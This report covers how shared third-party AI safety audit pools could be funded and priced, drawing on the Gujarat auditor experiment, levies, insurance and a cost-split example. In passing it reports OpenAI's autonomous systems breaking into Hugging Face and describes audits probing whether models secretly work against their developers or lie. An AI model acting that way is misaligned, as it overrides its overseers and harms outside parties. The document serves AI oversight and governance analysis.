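# Pricing shared AI safety audits: cross-subsidy, adverse selection and reputation in audit pools

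## What a shared audit pool is and why its price matters

In a shared audit pool, several AI developers fund third-party evaluation of their systems through one common fund or body. A developer that pays into the pool and is evaluated through it is a member. The idea mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a handful of companies build (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among them). These companies already let outsiders examine their work, but through separate deals between one developer and one evaluator. A pool would replace or supplement those deals.

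Someone then has to decide what each member pays. Developers differ in size, in safety record and in how much work it takes to audit them. A developer's safety record is the evidence on its past safety: incidents, audit findings, test results and how fast it fixed faults. A clean member has a better record than the pool's average, and a risky member has a worse one. Almost any fee rule makes some members pay for work on others. The fee also affects who joins, who leaves and how careful members are after joining, so a badly priced pool may break up.

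### What an audit consists of

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as an outside check on a developer's safety and security claims and an assessment of its systems and practices against some standard. The auditor sees confidential material to do this. An evaluation is usually narrower. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators put a series of questions or scenarios to an AI system and analyse the responses. They may want to know what the system can do, for instance in hacking or biology, or whether it behaves badly, for instance by lying. People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, and a single audit may contain many evaluations.

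*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) sorts audits by what they examine: a company's governance, its security, or the model itself. Each kind involves developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Separating these steps is useful for a pool because several developers could share the cost of developing a test, while most of the evidence has to come from each developer separately.

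For example, Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for safety risks, is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. The blogger thezvi quotes the plan in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under it, Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Questioning the finished model would settle very little of this. For the first stage, Apollo gets saved copies of models from partway through training, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

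Small research groups do much of the auditing, including the nonprofits METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Transluce, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Commercial firms such as the consultancy Accenture have also entered the field. Governments may eventually play a larger part. After comparing nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries, Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take a direct role in the most sensitive model tests and leave most governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight.

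None of these bodies can offer certainty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to get results that mean much outside the test settings.

### What drives the cost

The first cost of an audit is staff. Apollo's team at OpenAI is six people working for four months, or two person-years, on one family of questions at one developer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an investigation with less staff time. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site in total, and there was so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often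 wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Evaluators also need computing power, since testing a large model means running it many times. Transluce is taking no payment for its current pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing and supplies devices, infrastructure and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Secrecy is also more expensive than it sounds. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks, one-to-one training with live mock questioning, six levels of confidentiality, and rules that let only the researchers on a given evaluation see a model's output. Anthropic's restrictions are stricter still. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing,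 and that Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. A pool can share training and test designs among its members, but such restrictions may prevent it from saving money by sending the same team to all of them.

An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want periodic deep assessments, automated monitoring in between, and fresh reviews after major events such as a new release or a serious incident. Developers with frequent releases or serious incidents therefore cost more to audit. This links audit cost to safety record, but only loosely, because a large, careful company with many products could easily cost more to audit than a small, reckless one.

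Few prices for a single audit seem to be public. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but that money is for building capacity and doesn't show the price of one audit. A low price may also only mean a shallow audit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, so any comparison of fees has to hold all three fixed.

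### Who pays at the end of 2026

Philanthropy pays for some of the best-known work. METR takes no funding from AI companies and is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR acknowledges that developers have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model), so it still depends on them.

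The rest is done under separate contracts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

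Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. METR has the highest tier, and other evaluators get less access. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier receive less information, do narrowly scoped work and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

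Accenture's case shows the trouble with direct payment. Anthropic itself pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. On the day the arrangement was announced, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture appears not to meet that condition. Anthropic concedes part of the point. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, it prefers state or pooled funding in the long term but is paying Accenture directly in the meantime.

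OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who will work on very different terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower job than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks, needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will publish some findings.

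Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that nobody could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Without a standard, a developer negotiates its own audit, and outsiders have little basis for comparing one company's result with another's.

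More audit contracts are probably coming. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. Under it, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the reports. On December 3, the White House said the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, CNA reported. The accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, or on publishing results, which the National Law Review calls its principal weakness. The companies have four weeks and no pool to join, so each will most likely hire its own auditor.

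### What a pool can share

The word "pool" suggests money, but developers can share four different things, and they can share one without the others.

Money is the obvious thing to pool. In 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and several philanthropies pledged an initial $10 million to the AI Safety Fund, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*. The fund paid for academic research into evaluation methods, not for audits of the companies that contributed. An older example is closer to an audit pool. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of a family of German inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, offer it as a model for AI.

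Developers can also let a common body choose their auditors. At present each company picks its own, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes changing that. This could happen without a common fund if the body assigns an auditor and the developer pays the bill.

Test methods are easier to share, and developers have already done it. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise with four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written-out reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents the results. The companies shared a procedure and an evaluator but had no common fund.

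The last element is a public mark, which can be a seal, a grade or the right to call oneself a member. Brundage and colleagues propose a graded mark with four levels of assurance. The White House accord may unintentionally produce a crude mark, since all six companies will be able to say that they have an external auditor, regardless of what that auditor was allowed to see.

### What can go wrong with the price

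When members share money, some pay less than the cost they add to the pool and others make up the difference, which is called cross-subsidy. The cost a member adds, its incremental cost, is what the pool would save without that member. In an invented example, two developers pay $5 million each, and the pool would save $8 million without the first and $2 million without the second. The second developer therefore pays $3 million toward the first one's audit.

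A cross-subsidy may be acceptable, since members might want to help a small developer that could not otherwise afford a proper audit. It becomes dangerous when it leads to adverse selection, where a price or label that ignores differences in risk attracts risky developers and drives away safer ones. A developer's stand-alone cost is what it would pay for the same evaluation outside the pool. If the flat fee exceeds that cost for a developer with few incidents, it might leave, while one with many incidents stays.

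Moral hazard arises when a member takes less care after joining the pool because others bear part of the cost. A developer might rush out a model with weak safeguards, knowing that the common fund will pay for most of the investigation if something goes wrong.

Free-riding means benefiting from what the pool produces without paying a fair share of the cost. For example, a developer that never joined could run the tests that members paid to develop, then advertise its good scores.

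The public mark also creates a risk of reputational spillover, where one member's failure changes what outsiders believe about the others. If one member's model breaks into a hospital's computers, customers may start to doubt every developer with the same mark. A fair fee, with each member paying exactly its own costs, would not prevent this.

Experience rating, which sets a member's fee partly by its own past record, is one possible response to several of these problems. As of early December 2026, no operating pool appears to use it for frontier AI audits. In September, Anthropic wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and since then more separate contracts have appeared. Pooled funding has only been proposed, for example through an AI Assessment Fund or levies that a state would collect.

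Evidence on how to price a pool therefore has to come from elsewhere. Funding proposals and AI laws show what people intend, but not whether it works. Economic theory can predict what members would do, given assumptions about what they know and want. Other industries have results from schemes that charged and inspected firms, but the comparison is weak because safety is harder to measure in AI. Koivula and Tlaie write that a qualified technician could have spotted the fault in the brewery's boiler. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, so a fee based on a developer's safety record would be much less reliable than a boiler owner's premium.

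## Choosing how the pool is funded and who picks the auditor

An auditor that depends on a client for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, because a strict auditor may lose that client and other companies will hear about it. If a common body chose the auditors and paid them, a developer could no longer reward a favorable report or punish a harsh one. This is the main argument for pooling, and it would hold even if a pool saved no money. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment on polluting factories in India.

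### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

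Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for some plants. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

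1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

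The colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the comparison group to measure how honest auditors were under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors had put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal.

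The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some cheating continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Better auditors don't seem to explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new rules, though the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the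 limit.

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show what central payment does alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that central payment alone would do much, because plants that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones, and without back-checks a plant could pay its auditor on the side. The higher fee can't fully explain the results either. The researchers estimate that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, but the pool paid only about 21,000 rupees more than the market.

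The evidence for the separate effects of accuracy pay and back-checks is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but this comparison wasn't randomised, because every auditor under the new rules got accuracy pay at the same time. Auditors in the comparison group also became more accurate after a surprise back-check, which suggests that the checks alone had an effect.

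### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat pool is less like an AI audit pool than its name suggests, because the researchers raised the money themselves. No plant paid into it, so none could leave over the price. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to choose, pay and check auditors, but not about how to divide the cost among members, which is the harder problem for AI developers.

Random assignment would also be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do roughly the same job. Frontier AI has a handful of evaluators with different specialities, and it would make little sense to send biology specialists like SecureBio to investigate whether a model deceives its developers. A common body could instead choose an evaluator for each task, as long as the developer has no veto.

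Back-checks may be easier for AI audits than for factory audits in one respect, because a developer can save a copy of a model for a second team to test in the same way, whereas the air at a factory changes between visits. This would work for standard tests but would be much less useful for a long investigation like Apollo's at OpenAI, where a second team might reasonably reach a different conclusion. Paying auditors for accuracy would be riskier still, because it needs a trusted measurement to compare against. If the only comparison is another evaluator's opinion, the bonus rewards auditors for agreeing with that evaluator, whether or not either is right.

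A flat fee per audit suited Gujarat because the plants were similar and each visit took about a day. AI audits differ too much for a flat fee, but a pool could set standard rates for staff time and computing, which would still stop a developer from bargaining over the price of a particular report.

Finally, the plants risked penalties if auditors reported honestly. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of them. An honest AI audit may not make a developer more careful if it leads to no penalty, lost sale or delayed release.

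### A fund based on capital spending

The most specific proposal for a developer-funded pool is Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund. Each large company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (mostly data centres and chips), and philanthropies could add money. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

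Koivula and Tlaie put the contribution at about $10 to 50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 to 100 billion per company in mid-2025. They compare this amount to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Six companies would together raise $60 to 300 million a year. For comparison, Anthropic's planned spending on its arrangement with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year.

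The contribution rises by $500,000 for every extra $1 billion of spending, so a company that spent $200 billion in 2026 would owe $100 million. Koivula and Tlaie see this as an advantage because the fund would grow with the industry. But audit costs may not rise at the same rate. A company that doubles its number of data centres to serve more customers may still have the same models to test.

Basing contributions on capital spending would also favour developers that rent their computing. A developer that rents from a cloud company generally records the rent as an operating cost, so it could train a very dangerous model and owe the fund little. A company that owns its data centres would pay much more for the same training run. The fund would need to count rented computing too, or charge for computing used in training regardless of who owns the machines.

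A developer's contribution does not depend on its safety record. Two companies with equal spending would pay the same, even if one had a serious incident every month and took up most of the assessors' time. Koivula and Tlaie leave rewards for safety to insurers, who might eventually charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments.

Pooled funding could also make assessors dependent on the fund instead of on individual companies. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If the fund became the only large buyer of assessments, an assessor that annoyed its members could lose every client at once, so the members would collectively have more power over assessors than any of them has now. Putting an independent nonprofit in charge would help, as would a fixed contribution that members can't withhold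 after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors who work with a single company and giving assessors a protected channel to report interference. Gujarat's old system already used rotation, so rotation alone shouldn't inspire much confidence.

Brundage and colleagues also want the field to urgently seek ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and an appendix covers the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives. For audits in general, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between developers and auditors.

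They would also create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. It would be a nonprofit like the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public checks on audit quality. These checks are the part of their plan most like Gujarat's back-checks, and they could start without a pool.

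### What the new laws charge for

Several new laws and bills make AI developers pay for oversight, but these payments don't create a pool for audits. Some of the money runs a government office, while other provisions make a developer hire an auditor and pay it directly.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers frontier developers and puts extra duties on large ones, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. A developer that doesn't pay its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the penalty for late payment includes an amount equal to what it owes.

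The law doesn't define what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and only two developers have to pay, one with $1 billion in revenue and one with $9 billion. Equal shares would be $3 million each, while shares based on revenue would be $600,000 and $5.4 million. Both methods could count as pro rata, but the smaller company would pay five times as much with equal shares.

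The state's financial regulator, which collects the money, will presumably settle this by regulation, as it has done before. New York State's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.1* is part of the regulation that sets the basis for dividing the costs of supervising virtual currency firms, and it limits the charge to costs that come from supervising that business. For AI, the compliance guide in the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) mentions the payments but gives no formula.

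None of this money has to go to audits, because RAISE doesn't require any. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the law's final text, only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. New York is also setting up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks. The levy doesn't fund the centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

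Illinois instead has the developer hire the auditor. Its SB 315 has similar transparency rules, also from the start of 2027, and adds independent audits of safety compliance, The Paypers reports. The law creates demand for audits but keeps the developer as the auditor's client.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would limit its registration fee to the cost of running the register. Each large developer would separately hire a third party every year to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make any payment or its amount depend on the audit's results.

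That last rule prevents the crudest abuse, a bonus for a clean report. The developer can still hire someone else the following year, which puts pressure on the auditor that the Gujarat experiment removed by assigning auditors. The bill also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a major customer like Accenture could audit Anthropic.

The bill defines "AI-related development expenditures" as spending on the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI, however the company books it. A fund could charge a percentage of this spending, which would avoid the problem with rented computing. At 0.05%, a company with $10 billion of such spending over three years would owe $5 million for the period. The definition would need to exclude security and evaluation, because otherwise a developer that spent more on testing its own models would owe the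 pool more.

### Licensed verifiers or insurers

For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act goes beyond a yearly compliance check. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body, to assess whether their safety measures are adequate and report at least every six months. This approach, known as regulatory markets, comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The government sets the safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and developers must pay one of them for oversight. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than any agency and that competition will keep their standards current.

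Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that competition will have the opposite effect. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so verifiers would compete to be lenient, much as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that offers some evidence for the comparison. It compared two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

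Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and leave verification to the insurer. The insurer has a reason to judge a developer's risk accurately, because it pays more in claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the customer if it overestimates it. It also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer after the policy starts, and it can refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixes a fault. The insurer could use its own specialists for the evaluation or hire an outside firm, which would then answer to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

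He supports this with past examples of insurers funding safety tests. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but American car insurers still jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars, so carmakers don't control the money. A group of AI insurers could build an audit pool in the same way.

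This is also the only proposal here in which a developer's safety affects what it pays. Weil expects insurers to base premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys its models. They would charge more where the risk is hard to judge, which would give developers a reason to be open. This pricing resembles experience rating but relies more on test results than on past incidents.

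Weil concedes that insurance works badly for extreme risks. An insurer can't lose more than it has, so a catastrophe beyond its means hardly affects the premium. Suppose, for example, that a policy pays up to $2 billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that causes $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the premium would reflect only the insurer's expected cost of $2 million, or 0.4% of the harm.

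Weil says that for these risks the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. He might also add a government backstop or have all developers share the largest losses. He argues that the precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, are mostly the same ones that would prevent a catastrophe.

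This last argument is plausible for hacking and theft. It's weaker for a model that secretly works against its developer, since such a model might cause no claims until it causes an enormous one. An insurer would have little commercial reason to pay for Apollo's four-month investigation, which is the kind of work frontier AI audits most need to include.

According to Weil, advocates of licensed verifiers answer the charge of leniency by saying that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too easy on its clients. He replies that spotting leniency takes the expertise that the government is assumed to lack. If the government had a body with that expertise, there would be much less reason to outsource the work.

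The FRONTIER Act shows in detail how the advocates might answer. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The department could also order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, and expert panels could advise it on licences. This reply is stronger than Weil allows, because repeating a sample of assessments takes less expertise than overseeing all of them. Gujarat's regulator, for example, improved auditors' honesty without having to measure every factory.

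But the bill makes the repeat assessments optional, while auditors in Gujarat knew that 20% of their readings would be rechecked. Under the old Gujarat system, auditors invented readings despite the threat of losing their certificates, which is a bad sign for licensing without such checks. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone, so a careless verifier would risk its licence and reputation but almost no money.

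### The antitrust problem

An industry-run fund raises an antitrust problem that separate contracts avoid. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and members of a pool have to agree on what each will pay. A fee for shared testing isn't the same as fixing the price of a product, but the arrangement could let members learn about each other's spending and release plans, or set an entry fee that a new competitor can't afford. They could also agree to do less testing than any of them would have done alone.

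Koivula and Tlaie's remedy is to have the independent nonprofit run the fund, as the Meridian Institute at first did for the AI Safety Fund. The nonprofit would probably need to collect each member's spending figures in confidence, calculate the fees itself and publish the formula but not the inputs. Members would have no vote on a competitor's fee or auditor. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, and a pool that excludes a developer or denies it the pool's public mark should still expect a complaint.

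A levy set by law mostly avoids the problem because the government decides the fee. Insurance avoids part of it, since each developer negotiates its own premium, but insurers that share a testing body would need similar precautions among themselves.

### Comparing the forms

| Form | Who pays | Basis of the payment | Who picks the auditor | Does safety record affect the fee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
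| Separate contracts, including Illinois and the FRONTIER Act | Each developer | Negotiated price | The developer | Only if it makes the audit longer |
| Grants, as at METR | Donors and public bodies | Size of the grant | Evaluator and developer agree | No |
| AI Assessment Fund | Developers, with some philanthropy | 0.05% of AI capital spending | The fund | No |
| Gujarat system | Research funds | Flat fee per audit | Random assignment | No, but the auditor's accuracy affects its pay |
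| New York's RAISE levy | Large developers | Pro rata, base undefined | Pays for no audits | Not in the law |
| Mandatory insurance | Each developer, through premiums | Estimated risk | The insurer | Yes, mainly through evaluations |

Separate contracts are quick to arrange, and each developer pays for its own audit, so nobody subsidises anyone else. But the evidence against them is clearer than the evidence against any other arrangement, at least where nobody checks the auditor's work.

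Grants let an evaluator work without depending on its client for money. They suit unusual research that no client would order, but donors can lose interest, and a developer that controls access can still turn the evaluator away.

A fund is the best choice if the main worry is that developers pick lenient auditors. It can also pay for tests that every member needs and for audits of small developers that couldn't otherwise afford them. But someone has to defend a formula that will charge some members more than their audits cost, and this problem is worst when members can leave the fund.

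A levy stops developers from leaving the pool, since they can't avoid paying it without leaving the market. New York could in principle extend its levy from office costs to audits, but it would need new legislation and a much better definition of "pro rata". A levy also makes the quality of audits depend on the government that collects it, which is a drawback if officials are hostile to the auditors or lack expertise.

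The case for insurance is strongest for common, measurable harms, where insurers can use past losses to correct a bad price. Insurance shouldn't be the only source of money for research into catastrophic risks.

A pool can also separate the choice of auditor from the sharing of costs. A common body could assign the auditor, set standard rates and order back-checks, while each developer pays the full cost of its own audit into an account the body controls. The members would share only the cost of the body, the back-checks and the common tests. This keeps most of what seems to have worked in Gujarat and leaves members a much smaller shared bill to argue about. No one appears to have tried it for frontier AI, and it wouldn't help a small developer that can't afford its audit, but it's probably the easiest form for competing companies to accept.

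## Dividing the bill and finding who subsidises whom

If each developer pays for its own audit and splits the remaining costs with the other members, someone has to decide which costs are individual and which are shared. Individual costs, such as staff time spent on one member's models, arise because of that member. The pool would still have its shared costs if any single member left. Designing a standard test, training evaluators to keep secrets and running an office are mostly shared costs.

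The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already splits its bill this way. It charges service fees for work on an identifiable company, such as a licence review or an inspection, and annual fees for generic and other remaining costs, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Reduces Hourly Rate for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Applicants and Pre-Applicants*. For fiscal 2026, PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* gives estimates of $188.2 million in service fees and $630.6 million in annual fees, so only about 23% of the fee income is tied to work on a particular company. An AI audit pool that spends heavily on developing tests could also find that it can't assign most of its costs to individual companies.

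### Why some members cost more to audit

A poor safety record can raise a member's individual cost because its auditors need to look deeper. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months could cost $300,000 to $600,000. A longer audit with internal documents and staff interviews might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. They suggest deeper audits where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. An auditor who has caught a developer hiding a fault would presumably also want a deeper audit.

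Incidents also add to the bill, because someone has to investigate them and later check the fix. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), charges firms for this work. Under the scheme described in HSE's *What is fee for intervention?*, a firm pays only if it is in serious breach of the law. It is then charged for the whole original visit, the report, any specialist advice and the time inspectors spend helping it put things right. HSE (2026) raised the rate to £188 an hour in April.

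But a developer's bill can be high for innocent reasons, such as having many models. Brundage and colleagues point out that besides their flagship product, companies keep internal research models, previews for partners and versions for particular customers, and that auditing only the flagship could miss a riskier system.

More capable models also tend to cost more to test. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents handle problems in earth science, reports the cost of running the same tests on different models. Claude Fable 5 scored 85 and cost $3,271.57, about 77 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 60 and cost $42.61. Scores don't predict costs closely, since DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 74 for only $44.19. These differences don't reflect how safely each developer behaves.

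A few thousand dollars for a test is small next to an auditor's salary, but repeated tests add up. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one run of SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks, at over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, and notes that teams rerun their tests after each change to the model or the software around it. If a pool ran 20 such tests on five models after each of ten updates, at $2,000 a run, it would spend $2 million on computing. Cheaper computing may not help much, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even as the price of running models fell.

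A pool that treated a large bill as a sign of danger would punish developers for having many models or good ones. To avoid this, auditors could record the reason for each cost, with separate entries for ordinary testing, incident follow-up and repeat checks. Only the last two are much help in judging a developer's safety record, and even a careful developer will sometimes have an incident.

### Five developers and a $60 million bill

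An invented pool has five members, A to E. Their individual costs are $2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 million, and the pool has another $20 million of shared costs, so the total is $60 million. A is the largest company, with 40% of the members' combined revenue, and E is the smallest, with 5%. The numbers are for easy arithmetic and aren't estimates of real audit costs.

The table compares three ways to divide the bill, in millions of dollars.

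| Developer | Share of revenue | Individual cost | Cost alone | Equal split | Split by revenue | Own cost plus a fifth of shared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2 | 22 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| B | 30% | 3 | 23 | 12 | 18 | 7 |
| C | 15% | 5 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 10 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| E | 5% | 20 | 40 | 12 | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 100% | 40 | | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The "cost alone" column shows what each developer would pay outside the pool, assuming it had to buy everything the members now share. A would pay $2 million for its own testing plus the full $20 million of shared costs, so its stand-alone cost is $22 million. If A left, the other four would still need the shared tests, security and office, so the pool would save only $2 million, which is A's incremental cost. Any fee between $2 million and $22 million leaves both A and the other members at least as well off as if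 A left.

### Two tests for cross-subsidy

The economist Gerald Faulhaber turned this idea into two tests in a 1975 article on pricing in public enterprises. No member or group of members may pay more than its stand-alone cost (the stand-alone test) or less than its incremental cost (the incremental test). In *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, the country's competition regulator, the ACCC, uses the stand-alone test to find who is paying a subsidy and the incremental test to find who is receiving one.

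The equal split fails because E pays $12 million but adds $20 million to the bill, leaving the other members to cover the remaining $8 million. Applying the stand-alone test to each member misses this, because each pays less than it would alone. A pays $12 million instead of $22 million, and the others save even more. The problem appears only when the test is applied to groups. A, B, C and D together pay $48 million but could run a pool without E for $40 million, so they overpay by $8 million, the same amount as E's shortfall.

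The split by revenue does worse. A pays $24 million, $2 million more than it would pay alone. D pays $6 million but adds $10 million to the bill, and E pays $3 million but adds $20 million. Together, D and E pay $21 million less than they add. A, B and C cover the difference, paying $51 million for audits that would cost the three of them $30 million without D and E.

When each member pays its own cost plus $4 million, every group passes both tests. A group pays at least its members' individual costs, so it passes the incremental test. It also passes the stand-alone test, because it contributes no more than the $20 million of shared costs, and only all five members together contribute that much.

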